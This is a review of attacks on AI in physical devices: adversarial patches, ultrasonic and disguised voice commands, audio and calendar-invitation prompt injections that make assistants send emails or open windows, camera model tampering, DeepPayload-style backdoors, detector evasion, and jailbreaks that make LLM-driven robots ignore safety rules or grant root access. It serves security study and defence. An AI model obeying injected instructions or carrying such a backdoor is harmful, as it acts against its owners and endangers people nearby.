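Cars on sale show the same asymmetry. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on stop signs and speed-limit signs against four car models from leading US brands. In the original papers, such attacks also worked on unfamiliar AI models 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle worked, a rate of 6.67%. This appears to be partly because the cars' software stores a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attack meant to hide the sign must work throughout the approach. When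 the team accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

But two combinations did work, and the researchers found 100% success against certain functions of a commercial system, so an attack that happens to transfer can be very reliable. Attackers who can test many products in private need to find only one such case.

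### Speech that reaches every speaker in earshot

A single broadcast can deliver a spoken command to every voice assistant within earshot of a television or radio playing it. In April 2017 a Burger King television advertisement in the United States included a question addressed to Google's assistant, and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes answered it until Google blocked the recording a few hours later. The speakers recognised the words correctly but did not distinguish a television from their owner, so the advertisement needed no adversarial mathematics. But viewers could hear the command, and researchers have since looked for ways to hide such commands.

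The best-known way is ultrasound, which *DolphinAttack* (2017) tested on a range of voice-controlled systems. It relies on a small flaw in microphones. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the incoming sound s, but a real one also adds a little of s². The attacker makes a voice signal v vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with frequency f:

s = (1 + m·v) · cos(2πft),

where m sets how strongly the voice varies the tone. People hear nothing, because every part of s is above the range of human hearing. Squaring it produces a low-frequency part,

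½(1 + m·v)² = ½ + m·v + ½m²v²,

and the middle term is the original voice. The command first becomes audible inside the microphone, and the speech recogniser processes it like any other.

The range is short. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, puts the limit of the original attack at about 175 cm. With a stronger transmitter, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports 50 successes in 50 attempts on an Android phone at 3 metres and 40 in 50 on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. Raising the power 2.6 times, from 9.2 to 23.7 watts, extended the range on the phone only 1.6 times, from 2.22 to 3.54 metres. Range therefore grew with the square root of power. At that rate, ten times the range would take about a hundred times the power, which makes reaching a whole street this way unrealistic.

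More power also makes the attack easier to notice. *Light Commands* (2020) explains that loudspeakers have the same flaw as microphones, so a powerful one starts to play the hidden command aloud. One team spread the signal over 61 speakers to avoid this but still reached only 7.62 metres in open space, and a window shortens the range further. A newer method sends the ultrasound through solid material instead of air. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this method to activate assistants on six smartphones more than 89.8% of the time, but the transmitter has to touch something solid that leads to the phone.

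### Hidden instructions for assistants built on language models

Newer assistants pass sound directly to a large language model that can also operate apps and devices. An attacker can try to add a second instruction while the owner is speaking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models, without access to their internals, using ten kinds of disguise, including ultrasound, distorted speech and foreign languages. On average the models followed the attacker's instruction 49% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, the most susceptible, did so 69% of the time. The least susceptible model did so 27% of the time, but it also carried out only 42% of its users' ordinary instructions, so its lower rate may just reflect difficulty processing speech.

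Most of these results come from simulation. The researchers mixed the recordings digitally and used a sandbox to check which actions the model would trigger, without any real effects. They also tried selected attacks on a commercially available phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. In physical tests, the inaudible attacks weakened most with distance, while some foreign-language commands still worked at 2 to 5 metres, so foreign speech may be a better disguise than ultrasound at that range.

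An attacker with white-box access can hide the instruction in a recording that sounds normal. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the alteration sound like a room's natural echo. They optimised it over many possible user requests so that one recording would work whatever the user asked. Average success rates on 13 models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Recordings made on the researchers' own computers also caused commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to send emails and download files without permission. Many companies publish their models or close relatives of them, which makes the need for white-box access less of an obstacle.

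One altered song or video could in principle reach everyone who plays it. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) names public broadcasts as a possible route for a related attack, which made five models give harmful answers 60% to 78% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues' scenarios involve files and online meetings, where the assistant receives the audio digitally. If an altered song were played on television, the alteration would have to survive the television's loudspeaker, the room and the smart speaker's microphone. Plain speech can survive this, as the 2017 advertisement shows, but a faint alteration is more easily lost.

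### Sound that disturbs a camera

Sound can also disturb a camera physically. Many cameras contain motion sensors that detect shaking and a stabiliser that shifts the lens or image sensor to compensate. Sound at the right frequency makes the motion sensor vibrate and report movement that isn't happening. The stabiliser compensates for this false movement and blurs the picture. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Poltergeist, a 2021 attack of this kind, made popular object detectors fail nearly 100% of the time, but only at short range because it used ultrasound.

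Their own experiment used low, audible frequencies, which travel further, and a Logitech webcam without a stabiliser. They showed the webcam 100 photographs on a monitor while a loudspeaker played steady tones. At 20–30 Hz and around 155–180 Hz, the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. The detector missed some objects and in one case labelled a stretch of road as a person. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had bolted the webcam to the loudspeaker. They hypothesised that the attack would have a longer range but did not measure it.

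This attack needs no knowledge of the model. Units of the same product have the same lenses and housings, so they probably share resonant frequencies, and a frequency that an attacker finds at home should work on other units. But the attacker can't choose what the model reports, and has to bring a loudspeaker close to each camera.

### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Written text reaches far more devices, if a language model both reads it and controls something physical. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated this on Google's Gemini assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), using their own accounts and one of their homes. In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the assistant will read on the user's behalf, and the model treats them as if they came from the user.

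In the home attack, the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The victim later asks Gemini about upcoming events, which brings the title into the conversation. When the victim then says something ordinary, such as "thanks", Gemini opens the windows, switches on the boiler or turns on the lights.

Google had tried to prevent such jumps from one service to another. Gemini uses separate components for the calendar, email and the home, and only a central model may call them, so the calendar component can't operate a window. But the central model receives the calendar component's output, including the event title the attacker wrote, and it has permission to call the home component. The attack deceived only the assistant's model, while the windows worked correctly and received a genuine command from the owner's account.

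The paper lists 14 scenarios, which also include deleting appointments, leaking emails and starting a video call. The disinformation scenario relies on another researcher's earlier work rather than a new demonstration, and a self-spreading version is only a proposal. The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, though their own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The ratings are judgements of likelihood and harm, and the paper doesn't report how often the attack works. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the instructions take effect only when the user asks about the calendar, and not reliably even then.

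Still, unreliability matters less when each attempt takes almost no money or effort. The attacker needs each target's email address but no special equipment, and can send the same invitation to any number of people. Some recipients' calendar settings will block invitations from strangers, and many recipients won't have connected their homes to the assistant. Nassi and colleagues also warn of a version that needs no email addresses, in which the attacker puts the instructions in a fake restaurant listing on Google Maps and they affect anyone who asks the assistant where to eat.

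The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google says that before publication it added classifiers that look for injected instructions, stricter handling of web links, and more confirmation requests for sensitive actions such as controlling devices. Google reports that these defences held when it reran the original attacks and variations of them in internal tests. The researchers estimate that the full set of defences they recommend, which only partly matches Google's, would reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

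### The channels compared

The last column of the table gives the strongest type of evidence for each channel. From weakest to strongest, the types are simulations, laboratory tests, tests on products already on sale, and actual crimes.

| Channel | Devices reached per action | Proximity needed? | White-box access needed? | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch or clothing | Cameras that have it in view | Yes, from under a metre to about 30 metres in tests | No, but it helps | Product on sale: phones, a surveillance camera, some cars |
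| Ultrasonic command | Devices in one room | Yes, up to about 8 metres through air | No | Product on sale: phones, Amazon Echo |
| Disguised speech | Devices in earshot | Yes, up to 5 metres in tests | No | Product on sale: one phone; most results are simulated |
| Plain speech in a broadcast | Speakers in every home where it plays | No | No | Product on sale: Google Home, 2017 |
| Instruction hidden in a recording | Assistants that receive the recording | No | Yes, to the model or a close relative | Product on sale: commercial voice agents |
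| Sound against a camera | Cameras beside the loudspeaker | Yes | No | Laboratory |
| Text in an invitation | Every recipient with a connected home | No | No | Product on sale, before Google's changes |

None of these studies documents a crime. The white-box copy that an attacker gets by opening a device is most useful for patches, which reach the fewest devices, and for altered recordings. The channels that reach the most devices mostly go through an assistant that one company runs in the cloud. This makes an attack easy to repeat, but it also lets the company block it for everyone at once, as Google did within hours in 2017. A camera that runs its own model stays vulnerable to a patch until its maker releases a better model and the camera installs it.

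## Joining deceptive inputs to ordinary break-ins

An ordinary break-in can make deceptive inputs more reliable. An attacker who controls one camera can study its model and test patterns on it in private. If the attacker controls the victim's camera, they can also change how it processes images.

A deceptive input can also help an attacker break into a device. The attacker says, shows or sends something to a model and gains control of the device's software. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on products that anyone can buy.

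### A security camera as a test bench

HiddenLayer, a company that tests the security of AI systems, broke into three versions of the Wyze Cam, a cheap home security camera, to study the person detector that runs on it. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) describe how they got into an older model, the V3, with tools others had already published. On the V3 Pro, they found a command-injection flaw in the set-up process. If the name of the owner's Wi-Fi network contained a command, the camera would run it.

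Wyze fixed this flaw in January 2024, before the researchers could report it. The researchers kept using the flaw because they hadn't updated their own camera. The V4, which Wyze released in March, had the same flaw, and Wyze fixed it after the researchers reported it.

The flaw works while the camera is in set-up mode, so it is a poor way to break into a stranger's camera, but the researchers only needed control of their own. A software update protects the owners who install it, but an attacker can keep an unpatched camera and continue testing attacks on it.

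The V3 Pro's storage held six model files, with names that suggest face, vehicle and number-plate detection. The researchers deleted all six and the camera worked as before. The model it used was stored in the chip maker's own format, inside a program library that the camera downloads from Wyze's servers. A survey that counted model files in this camera's firmware would have included the six unused models and missed the one in use.

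The model for the V3 Pro also depended on the camera's accelerator chip. The researchers couldn't imitate the chip in software, so they had to run the model on the camera. Their own program for this gave unreliable results. They then connected to the link between the camera's main program and its detector, which let them submit any image from a computer and read the result. The detector normally output only labels and positions, but the researchers also got its scores by switching on a debugging log.

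Access to the scores helps an attacker a great deal, because the attacker can keep the changes to a picture that lower its score and discard the rest. Someone who can only watch for alerts learns only whether the score is above or below the threshold. If a picture cuts the score from 0.81 to 0.52 but still triggers an alert, it looks like a complete failure, even though the score has fallen most of the way to the threshold.

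In the weighted sum with 1,000 inputs, changing one input from 0 to 1 moves the score by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. A thousand such tests reveal every sign, which is all the attacker needs to build the best possible change. The attacker would need more tests on a real network, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

### The picture of a dog

The Wyze detector recognises people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces, and the camera alerts its owner to a person only if the person score is above 0.50. Tracey and colleagues pasted pictures of other things onto photographs of a person and looked for the pictures that lowered the person score most. They then printed a few and held them in front of the camera.

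| Picture held up | Person score with the picture visible | Person score with the picture masked out | Score for the object in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No person detected | 0.82 | 0.87 (vehicle) |
| Dog | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.74 (pet) |

The masked versions control for the possibility that a large picture confuses the detector simply by covering part of the body. The mask hid the picture but left the same part of the body covered, and the detector still found the person easily. This suggests that the images of the car and the dog interfered with detection, at least in these photographs. With the dog visible, the person score was just below the threshold, so the owner would have received no alert.

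The researchers didn't think a burglar could rely on the pictures, because the effect varied with their angle and distance from the camera, and slight movements could change the result. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024), a report from the DEF CON conference where they presented the work, says both speakers considered it too impractical to threaten camera owners.

That conclusion applies only to these pictures, which the researchers found by trial and error rather than by calculating a pattern from the model's gradients. An attacker who calculated one and trained it on many angles and distances would probably do better, though the patch experiments on other cameras suggest that the results would still be uneven.

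### Changing the camera instead of the picture

The same break-in let the researchers hide someone much more reliably. The detector reads its thresholds and labels from two settings files. They suppressed detections by editing the thresholds, and made the camera report a person as a package by swapping the labels.

Neither change depends on angle or lighting or requires anyone to carry a poster. In the doorbell example, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 hides a visitor who scores 0.60. The model still produces the right score, so someone who checked it for tampering would find nothing wrong.

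An intruder can also alter the code that prepares each image for the model. Sang, Huang and colleagues tested this on Android apps in *Beyond the Model* (2023). According to a survey by Huang and colleagues, the added code changed steps such as resizing, rotation and colour scaling, but left the model alone. The attack worked on 261 (81.56%) of 320 apps that used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for machine learning on phones. However, the researchers had to repackage each app to insert the code, so a victim would have to install the altered copy.

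Such changes may not last. On the Wyze camera, the detector's files were in a folder for temporary files, and the camera could download fresh copies from Wyze's servers, so a restart would probably restore the original settings unless the intruder also arranged to change them again after each restart.

### Why an intruder might still want a deceptive input

An attacker who can switch off a camera's alerts has little need to fool that camera with a printed pattern. The pattern is useful against other cameras that run the same model but that the attacker hasn't broken into.

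The other reason is stealth. A burglar would prefer a camera that misses only them and works normally for everybody else. A raised threshold hides everyone from the camera, including the owner, who may wonder why it no longer reacts when they come home. The changed settings are also evidence for anyone who examines the camera.

An intruder could achieve this by adding a rule to the camera's ordinary software, such as one that drops all alerts on a certain night, but an investigator can read such a rule. A backdoor hides the rule among the millions of numbers in a model, where it is much harder to find and interpret.

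### A model with a hidden trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The attack combines a break-in with a deceptive input. The intruder alters the model once, and afterward anyone who carries the trigger can deceive it.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, showed how to add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it. Their tool attaches a second, much smaller network, which examines the same image and gives a score g for the presence of the trigger. The output of the combined model is

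output = m × target + (1 − m) × original,

where the target is the attacker's chosen answer, the original is the first model's answer, and m is 1 if g is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the doorbell example, a burglar who carries the trigger gets the target score of, say, 0. For all other visitors m is 0, so they get their usual scores.

The added network has 30,625 parameters, less than 1% of the size of the smallest model the researchers attacked. They trained it with five photographs of each trigger, pasted into public images at random sizes, angles and brightness levels. They then asked 30 volunteers to make their own triggers and photograph them indoors, outdoors and in portraits.

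The best trigger was a warning icon on a phone screen, which the backdoor recognised in 89.3% of the photographs that contained it. The rate was 73.2% for a face mask and 58.1% for a handwritten letter T. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 93.5% for the icon, but this also counts correct decisions on photographs without it.

Even an 89.3% success rate is not enough to stay hidden from a video camera for long. If the result in each frame were independent, the trigger would work in ten frames in a row only 32% of the time. The attacker can improve these odds by holding the trigger still and, as Li and colleagues point out, by choosing how to hold it.

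The backdoor was hard to notice in normal use. It added less than 2 milliseconds to each decision and lowered accuracy on 2,000 ordinary images by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. These losses imply that the added network wrongly detected the trigger in 1% to 2% of ordinary images. A camera takes many frames of each visitor, so an owner would probably not notice if it ignored one in fifty.

Li and colleagues also tried their tool on 116 Android apps and succeeded with 54, meaning the app still worked normally with the altered model inside. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that resist repackaging, for example by refusing to run if the developer's signature doesn't match. The other 28 failed because of limits in the tool, such as file formats it couldn't read, so a more complete tool might work on some of them.

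In the paper's example, a trespasser holds up the trigger to a smart camera and walks in undetected. The researchers didn't test this on a real camera. The Wyze study suggests it would be possible, since Tracey and colleagues found public tools that convert ordinary models into the camera's format. But the attacker would first need control of the victim's camera, or of the server that supplies its model.

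### Altering only the numbers

Anyone who compares a DeepPayload model with the original can see the extra branch. Later methods leave the structure alone and change only the weights. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, a 2026 attack on phone models, as the first practical attack of this kind. It builds an editable copy of the model and calculates the malicious weights without training. The altered model can perform worse on chosen inputs or contain a backdoor, while still handling ordinary inputs correctly. Choosing which weights to change is the difficult part, because a phone model may have millions and its runtime doesn't calculate gradients.

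*Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that replaces part of a neural network with a small network that responds to physical triggers. The attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, which tools such as NeuroScope can recover from compiled code. The paper's experiments support this method. The paper also warns of a new type of computer virus that could spread from device to device and plant backdoors in the models it finds, though this is a prediction rather than an experimental result.

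Comparing the stored model file with the maker's copy would reveal a changed weight. To avoid detection, an attacker can alter the model in working memory and leave the file intact. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads the same memory rows until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The program needs no permission to write to the model, but it must run on the same device. The technique therefore suits an intruder who can run code on the device but doesn't fully control it.

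In the usual 32-bit format, flipping a single bit of a weight of 0.01 can turn it into about 3.4 × 10³⁶, which would swamp everything else in the calculation. An 8-bit quantized weight has only 256 levels, and one flip moves it by at most 128 of them. Quantization therefore limits the damage from any single flip, though an attacker may be able to flip several.

Compiling a model into machine code doesn't protect it from bit-flip attacks, which change individual bits in memory. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found vulnerable bits throughout compiled models. However, a change made only in memory disappears when the device restarts and reloads the model from storage, so an attacker who wants the change to last has to alter the stored file.

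### A sentence that takes over a robot

An attacker can also work in the opposite direction, starting with the model and ending with the software. The first attacks on robots controlled by language models deceived the robots into doing dangerous things, but the attackers didn't gain control of the operating system. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* (Choi, 2024) reports that a program called RoboPAIR wrote prompts that made such robots ignore their safety rules in every case. Researchers used it to make self-driving systems collide with pedestrians and robot dogs look for places to detonate bombs. *BadRobot* describes similar attacks through ordinary spoken conversation.

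Qu, Xu and Xiao used a single spoken or typed sentence to gain root access, the highest level of control over an operating system, on humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. They describe the attack in *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a talk they gave in Hamburg on 28 December 2025. According to heise's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, Unitree's G1 robot uses a language model to turn speech into actions. The researchers found sentences that made the model run system commands with full privileges, which let them watch video from the camera in the robot's head.

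It isn't clear where the model runs. Qu and colleagues call it an on-device agent, while heise reports that the robot uses ChatGPT's model. Both descriptions could be right if a program on the robot sends the speech to a model in the cloud and carries out the reply.

The Wyze camera had much the same flaw. It passed text from a set-up screen to its operating system, and the robot passed along text from a language model. The standard fix for the camera is to treat a network name purely as text. That fix is harder to apply to the robot, because its agent is meant to turn free-form speech into actions. If the agent had no permission to run system commands, the same sentence might have made the robot misbehave but could not have given an attacker control of its operating system.

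A deceptive input used to break in, like one used to cause a false alarm, needs to work only once, and the attacker can keep control afterwards. Attacks that are too unreliable for hiding can therefore be good enough for breaking in.

### Which steps needed the language model

News reports about the same team gave the voice command a larger role than the first-hand accounts support. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) recounts a demonstration by Qu and Xu at GEEKCON, a hacking contest in Shanghai. In this account, they took over a Unitree robot by voice through a flaw in its AI agent. In less than three minutes, that robot infected a second one that had no internet connection. Finally, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

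The organisers' page, GEEKCON (2025), describes the entry as a remote takeover that exploited multiple unknown vulnerabilities, and doesn't mention speech. The security firm DARKNAVY founded and organises the contest and employs both researchers, so the page isn't an independent source either.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a similar takeover that a reporter saw in person. Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the hacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller to operate the motors directly. The article does not describe either stage as involving the language model.

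Much of the Hamburg talk was also about ordinary flaws. As heise reports, the robot's radio remote control had no encryption and very weak authentication, so the researchers could use it to steer other people's robots. Unitree told them it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. The password for remote access could often be derived from the robot's serial number. The researchers produced the punches in the talk by altering the robot's control software.

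The spread to the second robot probably relied on an ordinary radio flaw too. If that robot really was offline, the attack can't have reached it through a model in the cloud. Fanatical Futurist names near-field communication, which normally works over only a few centimetres, while the researchers' summary lists Bluetooth and LoRa, a longer-range radio system. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw, found by other researchers, that lets one Unitree robot take over others nearby.

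| Step | What made it possible | Best account |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence gives control of the operating system | A misled language model with permission to run system commands | Qu and colleagues |
| Steering someone else's robot by radio | Ordinary flaw: no encryption, weak authentication | heise |
| Reaching any Unitree robot on the internet | Ordinary flaw in the cloud service, combined with the sentence | Qu and colleagues |
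| Infecting a second, offline robot | Probably an ordinary flaw in short-range radio | Fanatical Futurist, second-hand |
| Attacking a person or a dummy | Direct control of the motors after the takeover | Qiao and heise |

An attacker could take control of one of these robots through the radio flaw alone, without using the language model. The sentence added most when the researchers combined it with the flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which apparently let them reach robots anywhere. The sentence turned that access into full control. According to heise, the researchers put sales of the G1 at more than 50,000 units. They demonstrated the method on test robots, so the threat to the whole fleet is an inference from the shared software and cloud service.

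### Flaws in the software that runs the model

An attacker can also exploit a device's AI features without misleading any model, because the programs that load and run models have ordinary bugs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a chain of three weaknesses in the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 robot for research and teaching. One is in the chat service, which accepts "knowledge" files for its AI to use. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* explains that the service barely checks the names of these files, so an attacker can place a program where the robot will run it. Anyone who can reach the robot over its local network can gain full control of it this way.

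The robot has this weakness only because it has a chat service, but the language model makes no mistake, so a better model would not help. In late August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported finding no firmware version confirmed to fix the weakness.

Attackers can also exploit memory errors. A model file includes the size of each layer. If it gives a layer's size as 1,000 values in one place and 5,000 in another, a runtime that doesn't check that the sizes match might reserve space for 1,000 and copy in 5,000. The extra 4,000 would overwrite whatever is next in memory. This usually crashes the program, but in the worst case the attacker has chosen the extra values so that the device runs their code. A malformed image or sound file can cause the same error in the program that decodes it, before the model receives any input.

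Such a file is not an adversarial input in the sense used so far, because the attack does not depend on the model's answer. It also has to reach the device as a file, so an attacker cannot deliver it by putting something in front of a doorbell camera, which creates its own image files. The danger is greater for devices that accept files from elsewhere, such as a speaker that plays recordings from the internet or a camera that downloads its models.

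Assistants that pass text from a language model to other programs have a related problem, where text from outside can reach a dangerous operation without a proper check. At GEEKCON, Fengyu Liu of Fudan University presented an automated method that searches for these gaps and generates malicious prompts to compromise the assistants. The mistake in Unitree's robot is therefore unlikely to be isolated.

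Attackers can also hide malicious code in a model. *MalModel* (2024) describes how to store the code among the model's parameters. None of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, detected the resulting malware. The method worked on 41% of the tested apps that carried their own models, and in one real app the hidden code could download files, read text messages and take screenshots. The code does nothing while stored as parameters, so the attacker must also alter the app to extract and run it, and then persuade someone to install the app.

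Malware that avoids the scanner still has to receive commands over the network, where its traffic may reveal it. Systems that monitor for such traffic are often machine-learning models themselves, which attackers can also try to deceive.

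## Misleading the learned detectors that guard device networks

Small devices have little room for security software, so defenders often monitor them from outside. A program on the router examines each device's traffic for signs of an intrusion, and other programs inspect the files that devices receive. An attacker who deceives a learned detector makes an intrusion pass for normal activity without raising an alarm, but the deception alone doesn't give the attacker control of any device.

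### From packets to a verdict

A traffic detector usually summarises a connection, or a minute of traffic, in a few numbers called features, without reading the contents of the packets. Suppose a sensor sends one packet of 500 bytes every second. Its features for a minute are 60 packets, 30,000 bytes and a rate of one packet per second. If malware makes the sensor send 1,000 extra packets in the next minute, the rate rises to almost 18. The model turns these features into a score, and ordinary code compares the score with a threshold, as in the doorbell camera.

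Some detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks and normal traffic, while others learn only what is normal for each type of device and report anything else. Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili (2022) explain in *AdIoTack* why learning normal behaviour suits connected devices better than laptops. A light bulb does the same few things every day, whereas a laptop's traffic depends on what its user is doing.

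Malware detectors examine program files. MalConv, a well-known example, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes and scores how likely the file is to be malicious.

### Why traffic is harder to alter than a picture

Traffic features depend on one another, so an attacker can't always change one alone, as they could a pixel in a digital image. The rate, for example, is the number of packets divided by the duration, so changing it requires changing at least one of those. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort 13 common features by how far an attacker controls them. The attacker directly controls only three: the duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. Another five, including the rate, depend partly on these. The attacker can't alter the remaining five, such as the protocol and the size of the replies.

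Networks also impose physical limits. An Ethernet packet takes up at least 64 bytes, so ten packets can't total 100 bytes, even if those two numbers would fool the model. The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. If an attacker sends half as many packets to hide a flood, the flood is half as large. Attackers do have more freedom than with images in one respect, because the changes don't have to look natural to a person.

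The fast gradient sign method shifts every feature at once, regardless of these limits. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven standard attack methods and found that up to 80.3% of the altered inputs broke network rules. When they removed these inputs, the harm to the detector fell by 52% to 99.8% for most methods. Their 2009 data came from a general network, so the percentages may not apply to modern devices.

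### A flood disguised as normal traffic

Pashamokhtari and colleagues tested an attack that respects these limits on a live network with nine household devices. Their detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the past minute's packet and byte counts to predict which type of device sent the traffic. If 95% of the trees predict an Amazon Echo, the score is 0.95. A score well below the device's usual level raises an alarm.

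The attack was a reflection flood, in which the attacker sends a device packets with the victim's address forged as the return address, so the device replies to the victim. Decision trees have no gradients to follow, so the researchers used their white-box access to search the trees for sets of counts that would look normal and still leave room for 1,000 attack packets. They disguised the flood by adding harmless packets, equal to 2% of the flood for one kind of reflection and 14% for another.

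On three of the devices, the team ran the disguised flood for 22 minutes, and the detector missed it in every minute but one. It caught the same flood without the disguise. But the attack was impossible on three other devices. One of them, a Samsung camera, had already sent more traffic of one kind than the disguise allowed, and an attacker can add packets but can't remove them. The attacker also needs a compromised machine on the same local network and, for reliable results, must know when the detector takes its counts. A 30-second timing error reduced the success rate to 23% on a motion sensor but hardly changed it on a Chromecast.

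The forest was easy to fool partly because it had learned only from normal traffic. A tree may test whether a device sent more than 100 packets, but if no normal device sent more than 150, training gives the tree no test for higher counts. It then classifies a count of 100,000 the same way as a count of 120. The researchers fixed this by adding a ceiling to the trees for each relevant feature, set at the highest value in the training data. An Echo, for instance, never sent more than four DNS packets (requests to look up an internet address) in a minute.

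With these fixed rules added to the learned ones, the detector caught 92% of the disguised attacks. The attacks it missed averaged only 117 packets a minute per device, but 100,000 devices at this rate would send 195,000 packets a second, so limiting each device's packet rate doesn't protect a victim from a large botnet.

The false-alarm rate is unclear. The paper reports that the ceilings left the false-positive rate unchanged, but it gives that rate as 9% in one place and 0.09% in another. At one verdict a minute, 9% would mean about 130 false alarms per device per day, too many for a household to tolerate, while 0.09% would mean about one.

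### Tests under realistic limits

Few other studies have used real devices. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* (2024) lists 13 studies of attacks on intrusion detectors from 2019 to 2022. Only one used data from a smart-home testbed, and two used standard collections of photographs.

More recent studies consider more carefully what an attacker can do, but they mostly test attacks on recorded traffic. Debicha and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, trains a substitute on similar traffic and expects whatever fools the substitute to fool the detector too. Their attack changed only the three features the attacker controls, often by lengthening a connection by about a second or less. It cut the share of floods detected by XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, from 100% to 14% on one set of recordings and from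 96% to 38% on another. However, they trained the detector and the substitute on separate halves of the same recordings, and a real attacker would have to use traffic less similar to the defender's.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, studied a more limited attacker, who can change only when packets are sent. Detectors count packets in fixed time windows, so sending a packet slightly early or late can move it into a different window and change the features of both windows. The attacker needs no substitute model and never queries the detector.

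This timing attack never fooled XGBoost on the recordings where Debicha and colleagues had cut that model's detection of floods to 38%. It worked far better when applied to slow attacks that keep connections open, fooling a neural network up to 96% of the time. Some of those successes came from windows left with no packets, which gave the detector nothing to judge. Larger shifts fooled the detectors more often but were easier to notice. The share of traffic that got past a check for clock drift fell from 92% at the smallest shift to 34% at the largest.

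Neither study sent its traffic over a live network, so they don't show whether the 2022 result holds more widely. They do support its uneven pattern of near-total success in some cases and none in others. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026), *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) and *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) are less help because they altered features directly, and all three acknowledge that their results may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

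Unrealistic tests can also make detectors look better than they are. In *REAL-IoT*, Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025) collected traffic from a physical testbed of small computers that imitated smart-home devices. Detectors that analyse the pattern of connections between machines did worse on this traffic than on standard benchmarks. Part of the problem was drift, the ordinary change in traffic as devices receive updates and owners change their habits. A detector can therefore get worse even when no one is attacking it.

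### Malware with a few extra bytes

One wrong byte can stop a program from running, so Haddadpajouh and Dehghantanha (2024), in *Make your IoT environments robust against adversarial machine learning malware threats*, changed only gaps in the file that the program doesn't use. They filled these gaps, typically 256 to 512 bytes, with content chosen to lower the score from the detector MalConv. MalConv's accuracy on malware for connected devices fell from 99% to 82%.

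The fall means that only about 16% of the altered files got past MalConv. Evasion typically began to succeed only after about 1,000 attempts. An attacker can easily make that many attempts on a private copy of the detector, but would be conspicuous doing so on someone else's. The paper reports no test of whether the altered programs still ran, so even the 16% rate is unconfirmed for working malware.

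Later research has taken that requirement more seriously. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) requires its method to preserve the program's function. It also notes that most earlier work concerned Windows files, whereas many connected devices run Linux.

Some detectors monitor a device's power use instead of examining the file. In *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection* (2026), researchers added code to disguise the power use of Mirai, the malware behind a large botnet in 2016. The disguise worked more than 75% of the time against most of the models they tested. The 2024 figure may therefore understate what an attacker can do against other kinds of detector.

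### Sensors that report false readings

An attacker who already controls some devices can also mislead a model that combines data from many devices. A factory might have 20 sensors that send readings to a central computer, which decides whether a machine is overheating. In *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker who controls eight of 20 sensors and can see the central computer's decisions. The attacker trains a model to predict those decisions from the eight sensors' readings. The eight sensors send true readings most of the time, and false ones only when the decision could go either way according to the attacker's model.

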